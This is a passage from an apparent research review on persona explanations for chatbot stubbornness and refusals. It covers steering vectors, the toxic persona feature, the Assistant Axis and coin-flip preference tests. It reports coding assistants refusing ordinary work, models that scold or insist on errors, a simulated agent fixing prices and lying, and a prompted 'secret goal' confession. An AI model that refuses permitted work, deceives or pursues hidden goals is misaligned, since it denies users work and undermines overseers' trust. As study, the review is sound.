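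On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model trained with the comments from the start chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Adding the same comments only near the end of training did not produce this improvement. The models that had the comments from the start also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage over the ordinary model on these dilemmas was only about 2 percentage points.

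The voice of the comments mattered as well as their subject. In tests on the smaller models, a model trained with third-person comments or plain summaries of the document followed the written values about as well as one trained with no comments. This suggests that the model learned a speaker, not just a set of moral facts. The Pangolin model did learn from third-person statements, but it only had to learn one simple habit and the name attached to it.

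Post-training still had to connect the assistant to that speaker. When Minder and colleagues used ordinary replies from existing datasets in post-training, the benefit on the dilemmas shrank. Another test showed that some of the assistant's character came from pre-training. They removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the written values. The model with early comments still cited the excluded articles 21% as often as before, on average, while the ordinary model never cited them.

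Comments near the end of pre-training were enough to make the models better at refusing harmful requests. Removing an internal pattern linked to refusal broke that ability in every model, but the models with early comments kept their lead on the written values and the dilemmas. A model's readiness to refuse can therefore change without much change in the rest of its character. When a coding assistant refuses ordinary work, the refusal alone is weak evidence of what sort of character it has.

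Tice and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from adding their documents late, whereas Minder and colleagues found that values depended on starting early. The two teams used different kinds of text and different tests, so the results don't directly conflict. Both teams also used far smaller models and much simpler post-training than commercial chatbots use.

### Quarrelsome text and stubborn models

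These studies measured harmful choices, odd habits or broken rules. The most relevant experiment for explaining a stubborn chatbot would be to train a model on quarrelsome or unhelpful text, then test whether it insists on errors or refuses ordinary work. A brief search found no such study, but several come close.

Wichers and colleagues trained a small base model on 24,000 persuasive but toxic replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Four of the five inoculating requests they tried, such as one for a "very mean and disrespectful" reply, made the model less insulting than training it without a request and asking for politeness afterwards. The replies are the kind of text the forum veteran would write, but the researchers measured harassment and persuasiveness, not whether the model would admit a mistake.

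*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) found that fine-tuning on Reddit conversations made a model's replies to hateful comments more toxic, while fine-tuning on a collection of replies to hateful comments did not. *Incivility and Rigidity* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned on Reddit political arguments could be fairly civil, while one trained on both Twitter and Reddit was much less civil. So the category "forum text" is too broad to predict a model's character. Both studies concern the way models argue, which does not establish how stubborn they are, because a rude model may still accept a correction.

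*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports behaviour closer to the complaints about Claude. The original model usually gave balanced answers to a user's opinion. After fine-tuning on harmless persuasive text, it often took a firm side and told the user that it disagreed, though no one had asked it to persuade. The model may have taken on the character of a debater, or it may just have learned to answer any opinion with persuasive text.

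*RefuteBench* (2024) measures stubbornness by checking whether models follow a user's corrections, but it compares existing models and doesn't change their training. ChatGPT and Mistral often rejected corrections with a reply beginning "Sorry, but". The study suggests that they learned this in post-training. In one widely used collection of ranked replies about harmful requests, "sorry" appeared in about 10% of the preferred replies and 7% of the rejected ones. If that is the cause, the stubbornness is a habit carried over from safety training and can be explained without a quarrelsome persona.

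Training in the opposite direction also provides some evidence. Besides the calm narration described earlier, Jhaveri and colleagues tried character training on Gemma. On identical histories of repeated rejection, character training reduced misbehaviour by 29 percentage points, while calm narration combined with examples of the model checking its own work reduced it by 18.5. About 12.5 of the 29 points were specific to rejection, compared with about 4 of the 18.5. So character training can change how a model reacts to criticism, although the misbehaviour they measured was mostly cheating.

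The missing experiment would be fairly inexpensive. An experimenter could collect beginners' programming questions and write two full, correct answers to each, one in the voice of a patient teacher and one in the voice of an irritable veteran. A third set would reuse the veteran's answers but add a request for an irritable tone to each question. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has a scoring guide that could help. It is used to score whether a model stays composed with a hostile user. Despair and hostility both count as failures, and task completion doesn't affect the score.

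If the model copies only tone, training on the veteran's answers should make it rude but no less willing to work or accept a correction. If it infers a character, it should also start telling users to write their own code and refusing to admit mistakes. Both behaviours should be much less common when the training prompts included a request for irritability. The experimenter would need to test each model in forum-style conversations as well as ordinary ones, since work on conditional personas suggests the veteran might appear only in the forum-style ones.

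## Character traits measured inside the model

Suppose a coding assistant trained on an irritable veteran programmer's answers refuses to write a beginner's program. It may be imitating the veteran's character, or it may have learned a separate habit of refusing, and the reply could look the same either way. To distinguish the two, some researchers check whether a trait in the model's own replies occurs with the same internal pattern as that trait in ordinary text about people, and whether changing the pattern changes the behaviour.

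### How a trait can be a direction

Each layer of a language model turns every piece of text into a list of numbers, called the layer's activity, with more than a thousand numbers even in a small model. If the list had only two numbers, each reply would be a point on a graph. If patient replies clustered in one area and impatient ones in another, the step from the impatient cluster to the patient one would be a direction for patience.

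Researchers usually find the direction by subtraction:

direction = average activity on replies that show the trait − average activity on replies that don't

Here is an invented example with two replies of each kind.

| Reply | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, first reply | 4 | 6 |
| Patient, second reply | 6 | 8 |
| Patient average | 5 | 7 |
| Impatient, first reply | 1 | 4 |
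| Impatient, second reply | 3 | 2 |
| Impatient average | 2 | 3 |
| Difference | 3 | 4 |

The direction for patience is (3, 4), which has length 5 by Pythagoras' theorem. A new reply's score comes from multiplying each number in its activity by the matching number in the direction, adding the results and dividing by the length. A reply with activity (4, 3) scores (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 4.8. The patient average scores 8.6 and the impatient average 3.6, so this reply is about a quarter of the way from impatient to patient.

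Steering means changing the activity while the model is running:

new activity = old activity + strength × direction

With a strength of 0.5, (4, 3) becomes (5.5, 5) and its score rises to 7.3. With a strength of −0.5, it becomes (2.5, 1) and its score falls to 2.3. The later layers use the changed numbers, so the text should change too if the direction is related to patience.

Subtraction gives a direction even if the two groups of replies differ only by chance, so researchers have to test the direction. They can steer the model with it or check that it can sort replies they didn't use to compute it.

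### The toxic persona feature

Fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice can make a model broadly malicious. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o without choosing a trait in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activity into features. Each feature has its own direction, and only a few are active at a time.

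Their autoencoder had 2.1 million features. Using 44 prompts that might bring out misbehaviour, they measured how much each feature's activity rose after the harmful fine-tuning and picked 1,000 candidates. They then steered GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

Adding the strongest feature to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their malicious answers. The ordinary documents that activated the feature most usually contained toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. It also activated on prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a character to play.

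The same internal pattern appears when a villain speaks in a document and when the model itself gives malicious answers, and changing the pattern changes the answers. This is better evidence for a persona explanation than behaviour alone.

The other nine features include several for sarcasm and one for scathing reviews. Malice isn't a single trait in GPT-4o, because the features have different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while a satire feature increased factual errors.

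The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the tests at that level. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for insecure code. This fits the idea that training gradually strengthens a character, possibly well before it is visible in any reply.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering a well-behaved model with a single feature made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

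### Persona vectors

In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues automated the subtraction. Their system takes a trait and a short description of it, then writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. It subtracts the model's average activity on the second set of replies from its average activity on the first to get a vector for the trait. They tested it on small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They mainly studied evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), but also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Adding the sycophancy vector made a model flatter the user, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent information.

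The vectors became active before the model started its reply, so they could predict which character it was about to adopt. A developer might be able to use a vector for scolding to intervene before a chatbot scolds a user.

Training changed activity along the same vectors. For example, fine-tuning on wrong answers to mathematics problems made models more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucination. Marks and colleagues see this as support for the persona selection model, because the same vectors account for changes caused by prompts and by training. They add that the evil vector breaks down into features for behaviours such as insults and psychological manipulation, and that these features are also active on examples of those behaviours in pre-training text.

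Subtracting the vector for a bad trait after harmful training reversed the change in character but made the model worse at other things. Adding the vector during training and removing it afterwards prevented most of the change, with little or no drop in a general-knowledge score. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training no longer had to change the model to fit the bad examples. This resembles inoculation prompting, with a vector in place of the instruction, and it leaves the same doubt about whether character matters.

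### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared the Assistant with other characters a model can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with 1,200 replies for each role. They discarded replies that didn't fit the role and averaged the model's internal activity over the rest. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default Assistant minus the average for all the roles.

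This direction closely matches the largest difference among the roles. Evaluators and consultants are near the Assistant's end, and bards and ghosts are near the other. Traits such as "transparent" and "flexible" go with the Assistant's end, while "subversive" and "dramatic" go with the opposite one. When asked for its name in the role of a debugger, Qwen answered "Qwen" without steering. When the researchers steered it away from the Assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

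The axis exists before post-training. Base Gemma's pattern for each role was almost identical to the post-trained model's when both processed the role-play replies that the post-trained model had written. Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, toward the Assistant and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". Both models then described more supportive and professional jobs, such as therapist, and fewer religious ones.

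Base Gemma mentioned fewer traits from a neurotic group that included "anxious", "impatient" and "stubborn" when completing "I would describe myself as", so it already associated this direction with a calmer person. The published result covers the whole group and doesn't show how much stubbornness alone changed.

Distance from the Assistant also doesn't identify a particular trait. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from it, but the demon role led to more harmful replies.

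### Drift and capping

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models being studied stayed close to the Assistant persona while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that caused drift typically disclosed painful feelings or pressed the model to describe its own experience.

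Most of the best-known refusals and outbursts by coding assistants happened during coding, which should be the safest of these subjects. That counts against drift as a general explanation for them. However, Lu and colleagues did not set out to make the models fail repeatedly, and Gemini's outbursts came after repeated failures.

A model's position on the axis depended mainly on the user's latest message. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. These results suggest that the user's replies may do more to keep the forum scold's quarrel going than the model's own sharp sentences, which drive it in the worked example. The two influences are hard to separate, because what a user writes depends on what the model has just written. In the experiments on repeated rejection,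 hiding Gemma's earlier replies made it much less frustrated, so a model's own words matter for at least one trait.

Lu and colleagues limited drift with activation capping, which sets a minimum score along the axis:

new activity = old activity + (minimum − score) × direction, if the score is below the minimum

The direction has a length of 1. In the example above, a minimum of 6 would move (4, 3) to about (4.7, 4.0), raising its score from 4.8 to 6. A reply that scored 7 would stay unchanged. For the real models, the researchers set the minimum so that a quarter of their sample replies scored below it, and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

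Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a bad character, without lowering the models' performance on four tests of ability. The evidence on natural drift consists of a few replayed conversations. In one, a user had come to believe they were uncovering a new kind of AI mind. Qwen originally encouraged the belief, but with capping it was more cautious and suggested healthier behaviour.

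Capping keeps a model near its usual Assistant persona, so it might have helped with a chatbot like Bing's if the chatbot's hostility came from drifting away from that persona. It would not help if post-training had made the Assistant persona itself argumentative, as some users suspect happened with Claude.

### How assigned personas fade

Models drift back toward the Assistant as well as away from it. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of over 100 rounds. The user interviewed the character in some conversations and asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, in others.

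The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and faster when the user wanted ordinary help. Replies became more like those of the same model with no assigned character, and by the end, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two. Larger models kept their characters better but still lost some of them.

Lu and colleagues saw something similar in one conversation. Qwen was playing a broker who helped with insider trading, and a series of requests for explanations gradually brought it back toward the Assistant. Although it had complied with earlier unethical requests, it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of its attempts to answer.

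A stubborn character should therefore weaken once the conversation returns to ordinary work. A quarrel may last longer because both sides keep talking about it. MJ Rathbun's character could also be renewed at the start of each session by reloading its personality file.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues used the same prepared user messages whatever the model replied, so their conversations could not escalate as real arguments do. Still, one of their examples suggests that a persona can be enough to make a model decline a harmless question. When asked for Minnie Mouse's home address, Gemini 2.5 Flash normally explained where she lives in the cartoons, but as the film character Juno MacGuff it replied that it was "not some Disney character's personal assistant".

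### Features that appear only after post-training

The results so far suggest that post-training mostly reuses patterns from pre-training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B to look for exceptions. It uses a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for both models and gives each feature a direction in each model. If a feature's direction in the base model has almost no length, the feature probably belongs only to the chat model.

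Marks and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of the features were specific to the chat model. What these features represent is important for explaining stubbornness. Several respond to different reasons for refusing, such as a harmful request or a stereotype. One is active when the user states something false. Others concern questions about the model's own feelings, the limits of its knowledge, and information missing from a request.

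Refusing a request and disputing a user's claim are two of the main behaviours that persona explanations are meant to account for. Here both have internal patterns that the base model apparently lacked, which supports the rival explanation that they are habits from post-training. This also suggests a way to study Gemini 3's argument about the year. A model that operates as if it is 2024 might treat a user's true statement about 2025 as false information and activate a similar feature, but apparently nobody has checked.

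A small number of features can have a large effect. Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected chat features to the base model's activity, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions still were from the real chat model's. Near the start of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the selected features closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. The opening words often determine whether a reply will be a refusal, so counting features understates their importance.

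The crosscoder can't show whether post-training created these features from scratch or changed when an existing pattern becomes active. Marks and colleagues add that the features might extend the Assistant's character. A helpful expert in a novel would also correct a false claim, so a feature for false claims could be part of a persona even if post-training created it.

### Whether the tools favour reused features

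Marks and colleagues worry that features reused from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features learned from scratch. In that case, researchers would find mostly reused features even if the model also had many new ones.

This worry applies to the toxic persona result. Wang and colleagues built their list of features from GPT-4o's activity on pre-training data, because they expected the important patterns to form then. They interpreted each feature by looking at the documents and chats that activated it. A pattern that existed only after post-training could easily have been missing from the list or hard to name. Persona vectors have a similar limitation, because researchers must first think of a trait and describe it in ordinary language.

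Minder and colleagues found that standard crosscoders often labelled shared features as new, which would exaggerate what post-training adds. They changed the training method and got far fewer false labels. The standard design was also poorly suited to finding features that only one model has, so *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) introduced a version that sets aside features for each model.

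Even if the tools found reused features four times as easily as new ones, new features would still be uncommon, since a measured share of 1% would mean a true share of about 4%. A bigger concern is behaviour that the tools don't capture at all. In the Gemma experiment, the part of the chat model's activity that the crosscoder failed to describe contained at least as much information about the model's behaviour over full replies as the part it described. Much of what makes a chat model behave like one therefore has no named feature yet, reused or new.

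### The search for a stubbornness direction

Nobody appears to have isolated a direction for stubbornness. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a closely related one, which would separate giving in to a user from holding firm. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, then challenged each answer with a prepared message, such as "Are you sure?" or a complaint that the answer was upsetting.

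A direction's score is how often it ranked a case of giving in above a case of holding firm. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The minimum score for a useful direction, set beforehand, was 0.70 on questions that were not used to compute it.

| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for a wrong one | 41.8% | 43.1% |
| Changed a wrong answer to the right one | 12.5% | 14.0% |
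| Direction's score on the questions used to compute it | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Direction's score on other questions | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Score of a direction for whether the user had objected at all | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Llama's direction would have passed a test that used only the questions it was computed from. In an early trial with only 52 replies from Qwen, the score was 0.81 on the questions used to compute the direction but 0.53 on others. The perfect score for detecting an objection shows that the method can find a direction when a strong one exists.

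The result covers only two very small models and their activity just before they replied. A larger model might have such a direction, or the relevant pattern might be elsewhere. Most of the tested answers were also correct at first, and keeping a correct answer isn't stubborn. A direction for stubbornness would have to separate replies where the model keeps a wrong answer despite good evidence from replies where it accepts the correction.

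Another approach is to look for a contrarian trait opposite to sycophancy. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that subtracting a sycophancy direction from a model made it needlessly oppositional. It would not simply agree that 2 + 2 = 4, and replied that the statement was a fact and "not open to disagreement". *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) suggests why this can happen. Its supposed sycophancy direction turned out to capture agreement in general, and subtracting it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

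A model can represent sycophantic agreement and genuine agreement, where the user is right, along separate directions. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement left genuine agreement almost unchanged, and neither direction affected praise. The examples used to compute a direction probably matter a great deal. If the user is wrong in all of them, a direction computed by subtraction can't separate sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement.

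The closest measurement of a contrarian trait is in *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which computed directions for roles such as Skeptic and Devil's Advocate in Gemma and Qwen models. These directions were nearly at right angles to the sycophancy direction, so they weren't simply its opposite. Aamir and Bin Adil report that steering with such roles still reduced sycophancy by 68% to 98% as much as direct steering did, and that the models stayed accurate when the user was correct. This is better for users than plain contrariness, because a good sceptic accepts sound arguments. However, the result doesn't isolate stubbornness, which involves rejecting them.

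*PERSONA* (2026) includes a direction for low agreeableness, which it describes as being "competitive, skeptical, and direct" and valuing independence over conformity. This trait is broader still, since a competitive and direct person may be quick to admit a mistake.

Stubbornness may not correspond to a single direction in a model's activations. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that steering works poorly when the examples of a behaviour don't share a consistent direction, and that it often has the opposite of the intended effect on individual prompts. Refusing work, insisting on an error, scolding a user and giving up may have too little in common inside the model to share a direction. If one direction did control them all, steering along it should make the same model insist on wrong answers in a trivia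 quiz and tell users to write their own code in a coding session.

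## Whether the character or the model has the goal

A direction for stubbornness would show how a model produces the behaviour, but not whose preference it expresses. The model might only be writing a character who wants to win the argument, or it might want something itself. Marks and colleagues describe a relevant experiment on whether Claude's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing.

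### A coin that lands the right way

The experiment uses an unfinished message in which a user asks Claude to do one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, Claude should work out the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice. If it lands tails, Claude should write a program for poisoning a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The user announces the flip, and the message stops just before the result.

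Claude Sonnet 4.5 then continued the user's message. In Anthropic's earlier measurements of which tasks this model tends to choose, the dice problem was among the most preferred and the poisoning program was among the least preferred. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Excluding all other continuations, the probability of heads was 0.88 / 0.89, or about 99%.

A single prompt could mislead, because people may write "heads" more often than "tails". Marks and colleagues therefore made 50 versions, pairing each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones and using each pair twice, with the sides of the coin swapped. If a model wrote "heads" 60% of the time regardless of the tasks, it would give the liked task 60% when heads stood for it and 40% when tails did, which averages to 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the liked task a much higher probability than that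 across the versions. Its base model typically gave about 50%, so the preference must have come from post-training.

This result is hard to explain if only the Assistant has preferences. The Assistant can decline a task it dislikes, but it has no control over how a user's coin lands. If the model were only predicting what each speaker would write, it should have predicted a fair coin, as its base model did.

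The 50 versions use only ten tasks and one story about a coin, which limits how far the result generalises. The published example also pairs a harmless task with a horrifying one, so Claude may just have learned to avoid dangerous text. Marks and colleagues report that when a document with no user or Assistant begins with instructions for making anthrax, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changes the subject. A coin flip between two harmless tasks, one of which the model usually avoids, would help show whether it has a wider preference about what happens next.

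### Five accounts of what lies behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about where a chatbot's goals come from. At one extreme is the view that the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant to serve its own aims and could drop the role in an unusual situation. People often draw this agent as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, with the Assistant as its mask. If this view is right, someone could understand the Assistant's character perfectly and still be surprised by what the chatbot does.

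The view at the other extreme is that the model is a neutral simulator, which Marks and colleagues compare to an operating system. The Assistant is like a person inside the simulation who has plans, while the simulator has no goals of its own. A looser version allows post-training to add simple, goal-free machinery, such as a filter that blocks sexual content.

The model might instead contain a simple selector that chooses which character speaks. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for keeping users engaged. The selector could learn to try different characters until one holds the user's attention, so the system would pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it. The selector might often choose a quarrelsome character, because people tend to answer insults.

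A selector could also deceive users without any character telling a lie. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. It could learn to make Alice lie or to switch to Bob, who doesn't know. A coding assistant that falsely says it can't do a task might likewise be writing as someone who can't. Marks and colleagues expect any such selector to be crude, with an aim that is easy to predict from the training.

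The remaining two accounts put another humanlike figure behind the Assistant. The model may be writing as an actor who plays the Assistant, and an unfaithful actor could add his own wishes to the part, as an actor playing Hamlet might add lines calling for higher pay for actors. Or the model may be writing as the author of a story whose plot requires something the Assistant never intended. In a story about a patient assistant who finally snaps, the outburst would come from the plot even if the character never planned it.

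| Account | Whose preference it is | Why the coin favours the liked task |
|---|---|---|
| Alien agent | The model's | The model has absorbed preferences like the Assistant's |
| Neutral simulator | The Assistant's | The Assistant's traits leak into other speakers' text |
| Selector | Nobody's, though the system acts as if it had one | It picks a user whose coin avoids the disliked task |
| Actor | The actor's | The actor now plays the user and cheats |
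| Author | The story's | Events turn out as the Assistant would like |

Marks and colleagues explain the coin result under the alien agent, simulator and author accounts. The other two explanations extend the same idea. Since all five accounts can explain the result, we can't use it to determine which is right. But it does count against the strictest version of the simulator view, in which a post-trained model is still purely a predictor of text.

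Another of their observations counts against the alien agent view. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual conversation format. The model continued with closing brackets and file settings, as though the sentence came from a programming notebook, rather than writing a poem. We might expect an agent with strong aims of its own to pursue them in any kind of text, but outside conversations post-trained models usually behave much like base models.

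The idea that traits leak is also not very satisfying, because it mostly redescribes the result. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports a small experiment that makes it harder to accept. The experiment tracked Qwen 3 32B's position on the Assistant Axis during a conversation that gradually leads the model away from the Assistant and toward a character who claims to be conscious. Holding the model near the Assistant while it wrote its own replies made almost no difference to its position while it read the user's messages. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that the model uses the axis to represent the user during those messages. If Claude does the same, the Assistant should be largely inactive when the user's coin lands. But Claude was writing the user's words, whereas Qwen was only reading them, and the experiment covered just one conversation.

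A more informative version of the coin test would have the model play a character with tastes opposite to the Assistant's for a while before the user flips a coin between two harmless tasks. If the preference belongs to the model, the coin should keep landing more often on the task the Assistant likes. If the preference comes from whichever character is active, the coin should start landing more often on the other task.

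### Preferences that follow the character

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* by looking for preferences inside Gemma 3 27B. They had the model choose between pairs of tasks drawn from a set of 6,000, which included everyday requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. From these choices they gave each task a score for how much the model favoured it. They then found a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87.

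The direction also controlled the model's choices. Gilg and colleagues added it to the model's activity on one task and subtracted it on the other. At the strongest setting, the model chose the task where they had added it about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, the model chose the same task about 1% of the time.

They had found this direction using only the default Assistant, so it might have represented only the Assistant's tastes. To check, they told the model to play an evil character. Harmless responses had scored an average of 4.52 points above harmful ones on the same subjects with the Assistant, but the harmful ones scored 1.15 points higher with the evil character. A similar predictor built on a separate text-encoding model didn't reverse, so the wording of the conversations probably can't explain the change.

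The evil character's preferences correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, but the direction still predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. The model seems to reuse part of the same machinery to represent whatever the current character likes. In sample conversations, adding more of this direction made the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian, so a character's stubborn preferences may use the same machinery as the Assistant's helpful ones.

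If a single agent with fixed tastes were behind every character, some trace of those tastes should appear in all of them. Gilg and colleagues looked for such a shared preference and found no clear sign of one. This is some of the best evidence against the alien agent, but it has limits. A correlation of 0.24 leaves most of the evil character's preferences unexplained, and the main tests used only seven characters, six of them created with prompts. Choices between everyday tasks would also be unlikely to reveal a goal that only matters in rare situations.

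### Caution that stays when the character changes

Some tendencies persist across characters. In ANIMASK, the experiment with simulated story worlds, Zhang and colleagues compared each character's actions with those of the same model without the persona. A separate judge model rated how hard the character pushed in each action, using a five-step scale: yield, hold, press, oppose and cross a line. Crossing a line meant using force, threats, coercion, theft or deception. The judge also decided which steps the character's description supported, without seeing what the character had done.

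The main analysis covered the 2,824 decisions made by characters who had passed the interviews. In about three quarters of these, the description already supported the action the model took without the persona. The persona changed the action to a supported one in only 7% to 18% of cases, depending on the model. Where the persona conflicted with the model's default, the default was more often the cautious one.

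This caution mattered most when a description called for crossing a line. Characters then acted more mildly than described 20% of the time, compared with at most 3% when the description called for yielding, holding or pressing. Isolde Varne, a character in one of the stories, values her own supremacy above any moral restraint and affirmed this in every interview. At one point her description called for force, but she backed down, and so did the model without her persona.

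Zhang and colleagues describe each choice with a simple formula:

P(action) ∝ how strongly the character calls for it × how willing the model is to write it

Suppose a character's description implies odds of 3 to 1 that she makes a threat rather than a complaint, but the model's own bias against writing threats cuts those odds to a fifth. The odds are then 0.6 to 1, so the character still makes threats, but about 38% of the time instead of the 75% her description implies.

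This reluctance isn't obviously a goal. A model with a preference about the future should sometimes act boldly and sometimes wait, but the characters mostly kept their own goals, avoided irreversible moves and waited. Only seven of the 240 simulated stories ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 originals resolved their central conflict. It is hard to say what outcome the model could have been working toward.

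The experiment also can't show whether the caution belongs to the model or to the Assistant. When Zhang and colleagues removed Isolde's persona, the model fell back on its post-trained default, which they describe as the assistant's. The caution may therefore be one of the Assistant's traits appearing in another character. The coin experiment has the same problem. Running the stories on base models would help. If the villains base models write cross lines as often as their descriptions call for, the caution comes from post-training.

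### From "it is role play" to "the model has no such goal"

A persona explanation may not settle whether the character or the model has the goal. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to write his own code. One could argue that the chatbot is playing a role, that the goals in a role belong to the character, and that the model therefore has no goal of avoiding the work.

The first premise is less clear than it seems, because researchers mean different things by role play. *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026) distinguishes several versions. Shanahan and colleagues described role play by a model that has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues think that a model represents its characters' goals internally, but leave open whether it also has its own. Other researchers use the term only when a scenario is obviously fictional, and assume that the model otherwise acts on its own intentions. The conclusion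 that the model has no goal follows only from the first version, which already assumes it.

The second premise works for stage actors because they have a life outside the role, which a chatbot may not. According to Berger and Dung, the philosopher David Chalmers thinks that "stickiness" matters. If a system never drops a character, it behaves in every situation as someone with that character's goals would, so calling it role play no longer helps to predict its behaviour. On this view, the system has made the character real, at least for explaining what it does. Berger and Dung leave open how sticky a character has to be to count as real.

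The answer may depend on the length of the task. If a model has a 1% chance of dropping its character at each step, the character has about an 82% chance of lasting through 20 steps but only a 13% chance of lasting through 200. Dropping the character could rule out a long campaign, but 20 steps are enough to refuse a request or publish an accusation.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. An actor who plays a miser may also be a miser offstage. If role play fully explains a refusal, the refusal isn't evidence either way about whether the model wants to avoid work.

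The distinction between the character's goals and the model's also matters less once the system has tools. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which the developers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise a business's profit. It fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. The goal came from the instructions, but the system chose actions that served it, as someone who wanted the profit would. MJ Rathbun likewise did harm by publishing its attack, whether or not anything behind the character held a grudge.

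Berger and Dung argue that the distinction still matters for predicting what a system will do. If the system is only playing a schemer, it should abandon the scheme when it switches to a character who doesn't share the goal. While it plays the schemer, it should pursue the goal about as hard as a person with that character would, and most people stop well short of extreme measures. Changing the character would then be a sensible remedy. If the model itself has the goal, the new character might pursue it too.

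### From "it resists" to "it has a hidden goal"

The opposite argument is that a chatbot that keeps refusing or arguing must have a goal, because only something with a goal would resist so persistently. On this view, since nobody gave the chatbot such a goal and it admits to none, it must be hiding one of its own.

The first step fails in several cases, because persistence can come from an instruction, a habit or the text already in the conversation. Cursor's assistant refused repeatedly because of an instruction that the user couldn't see. Gemma stuck to its answers about the latitude of cities when its earlier answers were visible in the conversation, though this brought it no benefit.

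If there is a goal and it belongs to the model rather than the character, it should persist when the character changes. Gilg and colleagues' results suggest that many preferences don't. The reluctance to write harmful text is the best candidate for one that does, and it may explain both the coin flips and Isolde's retreat. But developers train that reluctance deliberately and openly, so it is a poor example of a hidden goal, and it gives a model no reason to refuse ordinary work.

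The last step is the claim that the model is hiding its goal. Even a confession can be weak evidence for this, as an example from Marks and colleagues shows. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning. The part they wrote ended with Claude warning itself not to reveal its "secret goal of". Claude continued with "making paperclips". It reasoned that nobody could detect the goal unless it brought the subject up, then gave the user an ordinary, friendly answer.

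An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible is a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have rewarded this goal. The prompt described the speaker as an AI with a secret goal, so the model more likely gave it the goal that such an AI usually has in stories.

A model has to name a goal to complete the unfinished sentence, whether or not it has one. If a model without a secret goal is just as likely to write "making paperclips" as a model with one, the confession is not evidence of a secret goal.

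A chatbot's statements about its goals are weak evidence, whether it confesses to a secret goal or denies having one. A spontaneous confession would be better evidence than a prompted one, but perhaps not by much. Marks and colleagues say that assistants early in post-training sometimes announce, without being asked for a secret goal, that they want to take over the world to make paperclips. Claude's friendly answer isn't reassuring either, since an assistant with a real secret would have good reason to give the same answer.

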